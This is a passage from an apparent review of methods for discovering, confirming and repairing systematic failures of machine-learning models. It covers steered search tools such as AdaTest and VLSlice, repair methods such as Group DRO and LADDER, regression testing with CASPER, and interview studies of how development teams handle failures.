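| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's descriptions had an average performance gap of 27 points on ViT-H/14 compared with ordinary images of the same objects, above the 20-point threshold that Johnson and colleagues used. Domino's average gap was 6 or 7 points. AdaVision's users searched only for failures of ViT-H/14, so the high rate on ResNet-50 suggests that many of the images are difficult for more than one model.

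Domino's figures leave out 62% of the template captions and 33% of the others, because they made no sense or didn't mention the category. One was "a photo of setup by banana". Even sensible captions could miss the cause. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images of a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom.

The comparison favours AdaVision in several ways. The researchers ran the sessions for two of the six categories themselves, and a tool's developers probably use it better than newcomers do. From each category, the researchers also kept the five topics with the most failures.

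More importantly, Domino had far less data than AdaVision. It searched ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per category, of which ViT-H/14 gets about six wrong. Domino first divides the images into 25 candidate clusters, with an average of two images in each. Much of AdaVision's advantage may therefore come from its huge image collection.

The comparison also depends on Domino's automatic captions. When people described Domino's slices in the study by Johnson and colleagues, most of the hypotheses the team could score were correct. A better test of steering would give both tools the same images and have people describe both sets of results.

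### Revising one's picture of the model

A person who steers a search also learns how the model behaves. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes auditing as two connected loops. In the *foraging loop*, the auditor looks for failures. In the *sensemaking loop*, the auditor uses those failures to revise a mental picture of the model, and the revised picture helps the auditor decide where to look next.

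One expert in their study noticed that a sentiment model labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. The expert guessed that the model might fail whenever a sentence starts happily and ends unhappily. AdaTest offers no direct way to request more sentences of that kind, since it only imitates tests the user has already accepted.

AdaTest++, the version by Rastogi and colleagues, lets users describe what they want in ordinary language and offers five prompt templates based on how six experts worked. One template gives the language model a sentence with a gap, such as "The employee gives their best effort but...", to complete in various ways. A diagram of all topics shows how many tests the model being tested has passed and failed in each. Users can also mark a test "Not sure" when the right answer is unclear. Several practitioners hesitated, for instance, over whether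 "She is an illegal immigrant" should count as negative.

Six practitioners each spent half an hour using AdaTest++ on either a sentiment model or a question-answering bot. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. Earlier studies reported 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList, but participants in those studies had a specific topic and some tests to start from. The study had no control group, so it can't show that AdaTest++'s additions to AdaTest helped.

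It does show how one search can lead to another. One practitioner noticed that the bot sometimes answered by repeating the question, so they opened a topic for this. The practitioner then found more examples while investigating a different failure.

### Starting from automatic clusters

In VLSlice and VISLIX, software first groups the data and a person then reshapes the groups. To find out which people CLIP associates with being a CEO, VLSlice calculates for each photo

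ΔC = percentile rank for "A photo of a CEO" − percentile rank for "A photo of a person"

A photo that scores higher than 85% of the others on the first caption and 60% on the second has a ΔC of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. The subtraction is necessary because a clear portrait tends to match any caption about people. VLSlice clusters photos that look alike and have a similar ΔC, and users build slices from the clusters.

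Slyman and colleagues randomly assigned 22 people to use either VLSlice or a plain list of photos sorted by ΔC. They looked for slices in photos of people and of houses. To measure coherence, judges tried to spot photos that the researchers had mixed in from other slices, which is easier if a slice is coherent. The coherence score runs from 0 to 1.

| Average per participant | Sorted list | VLSlice |
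|---|---|---|
| Photos collected, people | 107 | 141 |
| Photos collected, houses | 87 | 211 |
| Coherence, people | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Coherence, houses | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Across the two tasks, VLSlice users collected significantly more photos, and their slices were significantly more coherent. They did not find significantly more slices or overlook significantly fewer matching photos. The study did not measure whether the slices reflected real biases.

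Many people who used the sorted list labelled a slice "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits, yet they were fairly confident in their slices. One VLSlice user made the same mistake at first. After looking at visually similar photos with the opposite ΔC, the user realised that the slice was about men in suits and started a separate one for women's formal clothes. Counter-evidence corrected the hypothesis in this case, though the example comes from a single user.

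*VISLIX* shows an object detector's errors on a map, where users can select an area and save it as a slice. Six experts in driver assistance and autonomous driving each explored two detectors while thinking aloud, with no comparison group. One expert found a candidate failure that the automatic search had missed, by selecting a dense patch of the map that contained photos of people with horses. Only 32% of the detections of people in this slice were correct, compared with 61% in the whole validation set. As with the snow slice from the same study, the 32% may exaggerate the problem, because the map shows only errors.

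The experts also rated the tool's written explanations, and low or conflicting ratings helped expose bad ones. According to one explanation, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. More likely, the towels and pillows hid part of the dog, or the detector found only part of it. A team that believed the explanation would have tried to train the detector to tell towels from dogs.

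### Answering questions about a slice

A person can also guide a search by answering yes-or-no questions. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-5, which wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. The software might next show the annotator another question GPT-5 got wrong, about whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. The annotator confirms that the two errors belong together, and a small classifier learns from that answer which other examples belong in the same group.

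The software has to choose its questions well because the annotator's time is limited. Zhang and colleagues found that asking about the examples the small classifier was least certain of generally worked best. An answer about an example it already classifies confidently and correctly does little to improve the classifier.

They tested this on online comments from a public dataset for training toxicity classifiers. One slice consisted of comments with "disagree" reactions. A neural network learned to identify these comments with 85.8% accuracy from 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, about 8%. Across several slices, training on 2% to 10% of the labels gave accuracy competitive with training on all of them. For slices defined by identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, a few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy.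 The "disagree" and "sad" slices were harder, probably because their comments share fewer words.

The answers came from labels already in the data set, so the experiment didn't include a live annotator who might hesitate or make mistakes. The accuracy figures measure how well the classifier recognises a slice, not whether a toxicity model fails on it. Zhang and colleagues don't give the slice's share of the comments, which makes 85.8% hard to interpret. If 80% of the comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%. The method seems most useful once a reviewer has noticed a few related errors and wants to find the rest.

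### Does a steered search only find what its user suspects?

A user who types "stop sign in snow" has already thought of snow as a possible problem. AdaTest and AdaVision may then narrow the search further, since both search again where they have already found failures. The user could end up with many examples of one suspected problem and none of any other problem.

The practitioners who used AdaTest++ showed this tendency. One based questions for the bot on a nearby children's maths textbook. Another suspected a sentiment model of bias against Mormons and requested sentences that showed this bias, but no unbiased sentences about Mormons to compare them with. Two people testing arithmetic did not save the questions the bot answered correctly. Rastogi and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and note that it made systematic failures harder to identify.

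Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, tested a remedy called Weaver. A language model answers prompts such as "List some types of online toxicity", and Weaver arranges the answers in a tree of concepts worth testing. It doesn't show the whole tree at first, but looks for ten concepts G that maximise

diversity(G) + α · relevance(G)

Diversity is the sum of the distances between the concepts' embeddings. Relevance is high if, according to another language model, the concepts naturally occur together with the main subject. The weight α sets the balance between the two. Without the diversity term, someone testing statements about climate change might get ten variations on rising sea levels.

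Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT recognised people's stance on feminism and on climate change, using a re-implementation of AdaTest for one topic and the same tool with Weaver added for the other. They increasingly returned to areas they had already covered when they worked without Weaver. When they used it, they identified 58% more concepts, covering 48% more clusters of related ideas. The repetition supports the objection to steering, but the results with Weaver suggest that software can help users search more widely.

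Part of the increase may reflect convenience, because students could select concepts from Weaver's tree but had to enter their own without it. They found about 11 failures in 25 minutes with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect the wider range of concepts to help in longer sessions, but their study doesn't test this. Weaver also introduced a bias. Students who used it rarely explored some concepts that others did, such as STEM, perhaps because they relied too heavily on its suggestions.

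Even without Weaver, a language model's suggestions can lead people to ideas they wouldn't have had on their own. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker with no technical background to find gender errors in English-to-Portuguese translations. Unaided, the speaker tried combinations of 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about relatives and professions, and found four errors. With AdaTest, the same person found 32 errors, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

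The objection is therefore strongest when users rely entirely on their own ideas. Suggestions from a language model help, but people who use the same model may also share its blind spots. Adding reviewers also widens the search. The six practitioners who used AdaTest++ created 27 topics in total, and only two overlapped, even though three people worked on each task. Because suggestions can anchor people, it seems sensible for reviewers to list their own suspicions before seeing any suggestions.

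An automatic search of the existing data complements a steered one because it doesn't depend on what the reviewer thinks of. But a reviewer's suspicions can also be valuable, as when a radiologist noticed the role of chest drains. Neither kind of search can prove that a model has no weakness. Slyman and colleagues warn against using VLSlice to argue that a bias doesn't exist, and the same caution applies to the other tools.

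## How are confirmed failures fixed, and does the fix hold?

After confirming a failure, a team can change the model, control which inputs reach it, or stop using it for some purposes. The team then has to test again on new examples, because a fix may work only on the cases used to make it or cause a new failure elsewhere. In several experiments, researchers removed most of the errors they targeted, but in one of the most detailed, a single round of repair often damaged behaviour that had been fine before.

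### Which fix suits which failure?

| Fix | In the road-sign example | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | The team photographs stop signs in snow and retrains | The training data has few such cases, and there is time to gather more | The new data has the same gap as the old |
| Fine-tune on failures | The team trains the existing model a little further on photos it misread | Retraining from scratch is expensive, and failures are easy to collect | The model picks up a shortcut or forgets something else |
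| Reweight groups | Each snowy photo counts for more in training | The data has enough examples, with labels for the group | Other groups get worse |
| Remove a misleading cue | The team obscures the cue in the training photos | The model relies on something that only accompanies the right answer, like a chest drain | The cue also carried useful information |
| Correct the labels | The team relabels yield signs marked as stop signs | Many apparent errors are labelling mistakes | Reviewers "correct" labels that were right |
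| Add a filter | Software detects snow and hands over to the driver | The inputs are easy to recognise, and repair would take too long | The filter misses some cases and blocks harmless ones |
| Restrict use | The company doesn't sell the system in snowy regions | The failure is dangerous, and no repair is reliable enough | People use the system there anyway |

A filter needs testing like any other model. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 400 photos of stop signs in snow. The classifier then processes only the other 40 and misreads about 16, compared with 160 without the filter. But if the filter also flags 5% of the other 9,600 photos by mistake, the driver has to take control unnecessarily 480 times. The actual number of misread signs may be higher than 16, since a sign buried in snow could be hard for both the filter and the classifier to recognise.

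Restricting use can work even if nobody knows why the model fails, as long as people can recognise the situations in which it does. It also works well alongside other fixes. Gao and colleagues mention driving models that fail in unusual weather. Developers who know of this weakness can deploy such models cautiously while they add simulated bad weather to the training data.

### Why one round of fine-tuning is often not enough

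With AdaTest, the user fine-tunes the model on tests it failed and then searches for new failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg illustrate the need for this second search with a sentiment model that labeled neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. Fine-tuning corrected these errors, but labeling everything about immigration neutral was enough to pass the new tests, and the model now often labeled strong opinions neutral too, including "I oppose the Muslim ban".

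The second search exposed this shortcut. The user added strong opinions, labelled as negative, to the training data. After another round of fine-tuning, the model handled both kinds of sentence. The first set of tests had left open whether opposing a policy counts as negative sentiment, so someone had to decide that it does.

Ribeiro and Lundberg then measured the effect on two models. One detected whether two questions mean the same thing, and the other classified text as positive, neutral or negative. They scored the repairs with existing CheckList tests, which cover 53 topics for the question model and 39 for the sentiment model. A topic counted as failing if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. At the start, 22 question topics and 11 sentiment topics failed.

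For each model, the researchers chose six topics with high failure rates and prepared repair data in two ways. The first used 50 of CheckList's tests for the topic. The second started with five examples and repeated the AdaTest loop until new failures became hard to find. The loop took an average of 2.83 rounds and produced about 42 tests per question topic, compared with 3.83 rounds and about 56 tests per sentiment topic. The researchers fine-tuned each model on equal parts of repair data and original training data so that it would not forget what it had learned.

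A topic counted as fixed if its error rate fell from above 20% to below 20%, and as broken if the rate rose from below 20% to above it. Either change had to be statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In the vast majority of cases, training on data from the full AdaTest loop fixed the topics used for training and some others without breaking any. Training on CheckList's data, or on data from AdaTest's first round alone, often broke other topics. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference, because CheckList gave similar results with up to 500 tests.

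A repair can introduce new mistakes. "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" should count as duplicates. After training on such pairs, the model also matched questions about becoming *more* of two opposite things, and unrelated pairs such as "more British" and "less American". It had apparently learned the sentence pattern rather than the meaning. A new search after the repair can find such mistakes, which a fixed set of tests may miss because it targets the old model's mistakes.

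The table shows accuracy after training on all six topics. The harder tests come from other sources than the training data.

| Test data | Before repair | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs, ordinary | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Question pairs, harder | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

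AdaTest's data significantly lowered ordinary accuracy on the question pairs, from 91.9% to 91.1%, which means about a tenth more errors. Ribeiro and Lundberg nevertheless describe the data's effect on ordinary accuracy as negligible or not significant. The gain on harder pairs may justify the drop.

About 250 AdaTest tests fixed only 11 of the 22 failing question topics, though they broke none. A topic whose error rate rose from 5% to 19% would not count as broken, but a 10% threshold gave the same comparison between the tools. Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that the repairs may have introduced failures that none of their tests caught. Three or four rounds were enough for these 12 topics, but other failures may need more.

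The same pattern appeared in a commercial project at a large software company, where a team was building a model to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already searched for failures with CheckList and repaired them with examples written by GPT-3. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found many failures the team didn't know about, including some it thought it had fixed. For instance, the model still treated "John will wait for the decision" as a task.

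One team member then spent about three hours fixing the model. Teaching it that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task made it treat "the event will be attended by the dean" as one too. The next round corrected this. The team measured performance on two new data sets with F1, a score that is high only if a model finds most tasks and raises few false alarms. The model scored 51 and 54 without added data, 66 on both sets with the GPT-3 examples, and 77 on both with AdaTest's.

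### Repairing an image classifier with 600 photos

Gao and colleagues tried a similar repair on ViT-H/14, the image classifier that AdaVision's users had tested. They fine-tuned the model on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 failing topics, such as bananas on kitchen counters and lemon slices in tea. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary images of the same six kinds of object, because extra training on any web photos of bananas might improve the model's recognition of bananas.

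| Test images | Before repair | Ordinary images | Images from failing topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 topics, new images from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The 30 topics, new images from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other failing topics, same objects | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| 19 control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.2% or 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all categories | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

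The repair removed about two thirds of the errors on the 30 topics. Of the 18.6 percentage point gain, 9.9 points came from ordinary images and 8.7 from images of failing topics, so a team that compared the model only before and after the repair would overestimate how much the search helped. The images from failing topics also helped on failures that the team had not trained the model on, such as lemons on waffles, though the model still got a quarter of those images wrong.

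Gao and colleagues used control topics to check the repair for side effects. Before the repair, the model often mistook lemon tea for consommé, a clear soup. It could avoid this mistake by never answering "consommé", so they also tested it on pictures of consommé. The control for bananas on kitchen counters was microwaves in kitchens, and the control for witches on brooms was witches beside cauldrons. The paper gives two figures for the repaired model's accuracy on the control topics, but neither suggests real harm.

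These figures are averages, though, so a 20-point drop in accuracy on one of the 19 control topics would lower the average by only about one point. The ImageNet result is even less informative about the repaired objects, which make up six of its 1,000 categories. Gao and colleagues had also picked training settings that barely lowered ordinary accuracy in early trials, which partly explains the stable result. A team that chose settings for the largest repair might see a bigger drop in ordinary accuracy.

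The researchers ran only one round and, unlike Ribeiro and Lundberg, did not search the repaired model for new failures. Their control topics cover the side effects they anticipated. They also warn that smaller models may forget more during fine-tuning. Repairing an object detector would take more work, because marking an answer as wrong doesn't provide the stop sign's location.

### Training for the weakest group

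Fine-tuning adds examples, but a team can also change what counts as success in training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. As Yang (2024), in *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation*, explains, a method called Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead. Writing G for the set of groups, it looks for the model f that achieves

min over f of [ max over g in G of (average loss of f on group g) ]

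The original road-sign classifier makes 160 errors on the 400 snowy stop signs and 340 on the other 9,600 photos. Suppose another version makes 60 errors on the snowy stop signs and 480 on the rest. A team that went by the average would reject the second version because it makes 40 more errors in total. A team that went by the worst group would choose it because it lowers the error rate on snowy stop signs from 40% to 15%. Which version is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

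Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Some later methods don't need these labels for training, but *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) points out that their performance depends critically on a small labelled set used to choose their settings. For *SpurCon* (2026), people labelled only ten images for each combination of class and misleading cue, and software estimated the cue for all other images. The estimates had an AUC of 0.954 on bird photos, 0.973 on chest X-rays and 0.809 on skin images. The method still beat its baseline on the skin images when 20% of the human labels were wrong.

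Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, avoid group labels by working from text. For each class, their method compares the images that the classifier got right with those it got wrong:

Δ = average embedding of correct images − average embedding of misclassified images

LADDER first translates the classifier's embeddings into a space shared by images and text, then retrieves the captions or radiologists' sentences closest to Δ. For pneumothorax, many of these mention chest tubes, the drains that the classifier had come to rely on. GPT-4o, given these sentences but no images, proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes test sentences for each. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to the test sentences. Images that lack an attribute form an error slice if their error rate is at least ten percentage points above that of the whole class.

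To repair the classifier, LADDER uses the same scores to guess which images have the attribute. It then builds a data set balanced between images with and without the attribute, and retrains only the classifier's last layer on that data. This produces one repaired layer per hypothesis. For a new image, the system uses the layer whose hypothesis best matches that image. Domain experts, such as clinicians, are meant to check the proposed attributes before the repair.

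The table shows accuracy on the weakest group. In Waterbirds, a standard test for misleading cues, researchers pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear over water. DFR is an older method that also retrains the last layer on balanced data, but it uses known group labels.

| Data | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | LADDER |
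|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 69.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 62.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| NIH chest X-rays | Chest drain | 60.3% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RSNA mammograms | Calcifications | 69.8% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| VinDr mammograms | Calcifications | 45.6% | 67.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

LADDER did best on all five data sets, though its lead on CelebA is within the variation between training runs. For the medical images, the table lists zero variation for every method, which is hard to believe for three separate runs, so it is unclear how much of LADDER's lead on those images is due to chance.

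A hospital would have to check false alarms as well as the medical scores before it accepted the repair. The weakest group in the medical data consists only of patients who have the condition, such as those with a pneumothorax and no drain, so a classifier that answered "pneumothorax" for every film would score 100% on that group.

Ghosh and colleagues report that correcting a model's reliance on one misleading cue can make it worse on other groups, so LADDER trains a separate layer for each cue. The choice of layer also needs testing, because a wrong choice could undo the repair for an individual patient.

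### Obscuring a misleading cue

A person can also show the software which part of an image the model should ignore. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) uses heatmaps that mark the areas that most influence a prediction. It groups images with similar influential areas into "slices" and summarises each slice in one synthetic picture. A reviewer labels a slice "core" if the model relies on the right thing, such as the bird in a bird photo, or "spurious" if it relies on something like the background. The software estimates labels for neighbouring slices, and the reviewer checks them.

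The tool then adds random noise to the misleading areas and retrains the model on the altered images:

x′ = x + m ⊙ z

Here x is the original image, m is the heatmap, z is random noise, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Areas with no influence stay unchanged. A background covered in noise no longer helps predict the kind of bird, so the model has to rely more on the bird.

This approach can find problems before they cause errors. In a hair-colour classifier with 98.0% accuracy, reviewers found slices in which the model relied on mouths and eyes but still had perfect accuracy, so a search for errors would have missed them. In another slice, the model was right and the labels were wrong, so the fix is to correct the labels.

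After Xuan and colleagues' repair, overall accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. A score for how well the model does from the birds themselves rose from 83.0% to 87.4%, while the corresponding score for the misleading areas fell from 82.8% to 77.9%. The hair-colour classifier also came to rely less on misleading areas, but its overall accuracy hardly changed, so the repair would not have been visible from overall accuracy alone. Xuan and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, so their repair can't be compared directly with LADDER's. Ten machine learning experts tried the tool and liked it, but their ratings don't measure whether the repair worked.

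The heatmaps can mislead, which is one reason to keep a reviewer involved. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024) suggest that the reviewer's workload can be small. Their method, *SLIM*, uses human judgements of the model's attention on fewer than 3% of the images to select a smaller, better-balanced training set.

### Why a repaired failure needs new tests

A model can learn the answers to 20 snow photos without getting better at handling snow in other photos, so passing the same tests after training on them is no evidence that the repair works. Ribeiro and Lundberg note that fine-tuning on a set of tests makes that set invalid for testing. They consider this a minor problem for AdaTest, which can produce more tests quickly, but a serious one for suites that people wrote by hand, like CheckList.

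Teams can hold back some examples before the repair to test whether it worked. Gao and colleagues trained on 20 images per topic and tested on 50 others. They also collected 50 images per topic from Google, in case the model had only adapted to the style of LAION-5B, and removed near-duplicates of the training images. Searching the repaired model again can expose a new shortcut, but it can't replace testing on held-out examples.

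Fifty images are still too few to measure the error rate on a single topic precisely. If the repaired road-sign classifier misreads 3 of 50 new photos of snowy stop signs, its error rate on them is 6%, close to the overall 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. That is clearly better than 40%, but snow may still be a problem.

Trying several repairs brings back the winner's curse. Suppose five repaired versions each misread 10% of snowy stop signs, and the team tests each version on a different set of 50 photos. The best of the five will typically make only two or three errors, so its error rate will seem to be about 5%. The team should measure the chosen version's error rate again on new photos.

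Tests that the model has trained on still belong in the regression suite, because failing one is a clear warning when the training covered the answer. Passing one is weak evidence that a repair worked, so the suite should record which tests the team has trained on. It also needs some tests that are never used for training.

Ribeiro and Lundberg gave AdaTest to a team responsible for a model that matches text with videos. Outside reviewers had already attacked the model several times, but one short session with AdaTest exposed previously undetected gender bias. The team valued having a suite of tests to run on future versions and set out to build similar suites for all its models in use.

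### Choosing what to retest after a change

Rerunning a whole suite can be expensive for a system built on a language model, where one test may be a whole programming task. *CASPER* proposes testing a few examples from each slice and using the results to decide which slices to examine first. Its experiments ran Mini-swe-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs, on 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects.

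CASPER uses the old version's logs to calculate ten measures of how the system worked on each bug, including the share of steps spent on testing and whether its edits concentrated on one file. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate groupings, then divides the bugs into slices. The bugs in a slice should have similar measures, and the old version should have fixed nearly all or nearly none of them. They need not share a property that a person can name.

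After a change, CASPER runs one to four bugs from each slice on the new version. A classifier uses the change in the failure rate and the share of the slice tested to predict whether the slice got better, worse or stayed the same. Slices that probably got worse go to the top of the list.

| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
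| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, the system improved overall while some slices got worse. But a slice counted as worse after any rise in its failure rate, even one extra failure among five to 19 bugs. The slices also came from the old version's results, so a slice in which the old version had fixed every bug could only stay the same or get worse. If each bug in such a slice of ten had a 2% chance of failing on a rerun by chance alone, 18% of these slices would seem to get worse without any change to the system. Some of the losses in the table are probably such noise.

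In all four cases, CASPER's order scored higher than a random one for finding worsened slices early, by 8% to 34% with one bug tested per slice and by 37% to 46% with four. However, testing four bugs from each of the 52 slices takes 208 runs, already 42% of the full suite. The figures also come from the best of 12 variants in each case, chosen after the results were known. For the change from Sonnet to Opus, one variant did worse than random order.

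CASPER's ranking does not account for harm, so a slice with a small but dangerous failure could rank near the bottom. A team should therefore rerun the tests for its most serious past failures after every change, whatever their rank.

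## How do development teams find and handle failures in practice?

Developers in companies mostly look for failures by hand. They read through errors, try their own inputs and wait for complaints. Few use the search tools that researchers have built. The evidence comes from interviews, so it reflects what people say they do, but four studies of quite different teams, published between 2019 and 2026, largely agree.

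### What developers look for and what they overlook

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to imagine that an intern had left behind a model that uses a photo to tell a blind person which room they are in, and that the company wanted to know whether it could release the model. Participants saw sample photos, the model's accuracy and a *confusion matrix*, a table of which rooms the model mistakes for which. They then talked through what they would do.

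The researchers had hidden several problems in the material. The intern had collected the photos from the web, where rooms tend to look bright and expensive, but blind users would photograph their own homes with ordinary cameras. The model got only one of the sample kitchens wrong, and that was the only kitchen with stools.

Most participants used the confusion matrix to look for the rooms with the most errors. Only two worried that users' photos would differ from the web photos in ways that could cause the model to make errors. Six considered errors that the model makes with high confidence, which are hard to notice in use. Among the more experienced participants, three quarters discussed looking for hidden problems only after the interviewer raised the subject. The intern's test photos came from the same web search as the training photos, so the confusion matrix could not reveal how users'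 photos would differ.

Participants readily formed hypotheses, for example that the training photos contained too few unusual beds, but only three described testing a hypothesis before acting on it. One of them would mask everything in a kitchen photo that wasn't white, to see whether the model relied on white surfaces. Most of the others would change the data or the model, retrain, and see whether the results improved. That is slow, and an improvement doesn't show that the hypothesis was right. When Gao and colleagues repaired their image classifier, ordinary photos alone produced more than half the gain.

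The participants had no working model in front of them, which may have made careful testing seem less natural than it would at work.

Developers often learn about fairness problems from people outside their team. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. One engineer said you'll know about fairness issues "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious issues only after release, despite running user studies.

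One difficulty is knowing which groups to check. Teams think of gender and ethnicity first, but for software that grades essays, the group that matters may be people writing in a second language. A known failure can also be hard to fix without the right knowledge. One team's image-captioning system kept misidentifying celebrities from some countries. Adding photos was harder than it sounded because, as a developer pointed out, nobody on the team knew what all these people looked like.

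Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had attracted bad press, and many of the people they interviewed cared enough about fairness to work on it in their own time. The average team may well do less about fairness than the teams in this study.

### Why research tools go unused

Many developers have never heard of the methods in the research literature. Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues mentioned almost none of them, apart from heatmaps of the image areas that influence a prediction and one plot that groups similar images. They had picked up their procedures for handling failures from colleagues, blog posts and experience, and none had learned one in a course.

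Better publicity would solve only part of the problem. *Zeno* (2023), which introduced an evaluation tool of that name, began with interviews of 18 practitioners who worked on chatbots, speech, finance, health and other products. Ten built test sets to check suspected failures but wrote their own scripts, mainly because existing tools didn't support their kind of data or model. The other eight wanted to test in more detail than they did. Two were trying out automatic ways to find failures, for example by clustering errors, but still relied mainly on feedback from people.

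Some tools also require information that a team can't get. Fairness audits usually assume that the auditor knows each user's race or gender, but companies that sell to American schools typically aren't allowed to collect this. A hiring company in the study by Holstein and colleagues built a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided against using it because the guesses might introduce their own biases.

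Time is also an obstacle. In the same survey, 36% of respondents said that their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and such a team is unlikely to adopt a tool that takes two days to set up.

### Teams that build with language models

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, the newest of the four studies, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on top of language models, usually models that another company trained. The interviews took place between February and May 2025. The products included a system that writes up medical conversations, a legal research tool and a voice assistant for cars.

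Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", in which someone tries a range of inputs and forms an impression. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and fifteen worked with experts such as lawyers. Thirteen used some kind of automated test, but one called the standard public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. Only three used a language model to score the outputs.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models and that researchers should support them. Vibe checks are a good way to form hypotheses. One participant, who worked on tools for the police, used a first round of casual prompting to decide what to look for. He then generated many responses with different models, prompts and settings, and asked users to rate them. A team that stops after the first round has little idea how often a failure occurs, because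 it has seen only a few conversations.

User feedback may not identify the cause of a failure. A thumbs-down on a legal answer, for example, doesn't show whether the model cited the wrong case or misread the right one. Users and developers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In tests of the car assistant, the model sometimes did something only loosely related to the request, which engineers considered a bug but users enjoyed.

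The study's main finding is that teams collect results they can't act on. Suppose a chatbot that answers questions from company documents gives a wrong answer. The software may have retrieved the wrong document, the developers' instructions may be unclear, or the model may have misinterpreted the text. Each problem needs a different fix. A team can often narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, for example by giving the model the right document and repeating the question. One participant also linked every test to a written requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met.

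Most participants had no process this orderly. Eleven were trying to turn their habits into reusable tests, but most of them said they had made less progress than they wanted. Larger companies have similar trouble. According to van der Maden and colleagues, an earlier study of Microsoft teams found that only 36% had proper ways to evaluate what they built with language models.

### Keeping a record of slices and tests

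A team that relies on scripts and memory tends to lose track of what it has already found. All 18 people interviewed for *Zeno* updated their models repeatedly, and the results of old tests were often scattered or lost. Some updates came from outside suppliers. One company's product needed transcripts that included "um", so the company had to change its speech-to-text supplier after Google's service stopped transcribing the word.

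Zeno, the tool developed from these interviews, stores the slices and their scores together. A developer first writes two short functions, one that runs the model and one that calculates a score. Optional functions can extract a new attribute from each example, such as the loudness of a recording, or alter the examples, such as by adding noise. Colleagues who don't program can then filter the data by any attribute, see the score for that subset and save it as a slice. A second screen shows how every version of the model scores on each saved slice. Users can set a required score for a slice, and Zeno marks in red any version that doesn't meet it.

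For the road-sign classifier, the record might look like this, with invented figures:

| Saved slice | Required accuracy | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photos | 95% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Stop signs in snow | 85% | 60% (fails) | 88% | 90% |
| Signs at night | 93% | 95% | 94% | 92% (fails) |

Version 3 has the best overall accuracy and the best result in snow, but the team would see that it has become less accurate at night. Zeno also fits a straight line through each slice's scores and warns of a statistically significant decline. With three versions, that warning would probably come too late. The fall from 95% to 92% looks steady, but a line through three points has a p-value of about 0.12, so the team would find the problem first by checking the required score.

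Someone still has to choose which slices of the data to test and which scores to use. The table can include a row for snowy photos only if someone has recorded which photos show snow or a function can extract that information. Too many tests can also slow a team down. One chatbot engineer said their test set grew so large that progress became very hard when they allowed fewer than five failures.

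Four practitioners tried Zeno on models they knew. One was auditing a breast cancer classifier that was 80% accurate on 6,635 images, which came with almost no records. On the advice of imaging researchers, the auditor added functions that measured properties such as grey levels. The auditor found that the model did much worse on dense tissue, which human radiologists also find difficult. Many of the images also showed only background, which distorted the overall accuracy. Another participant confirmed that a model for locating a speaker worked well at up to three metres and poorly at five.

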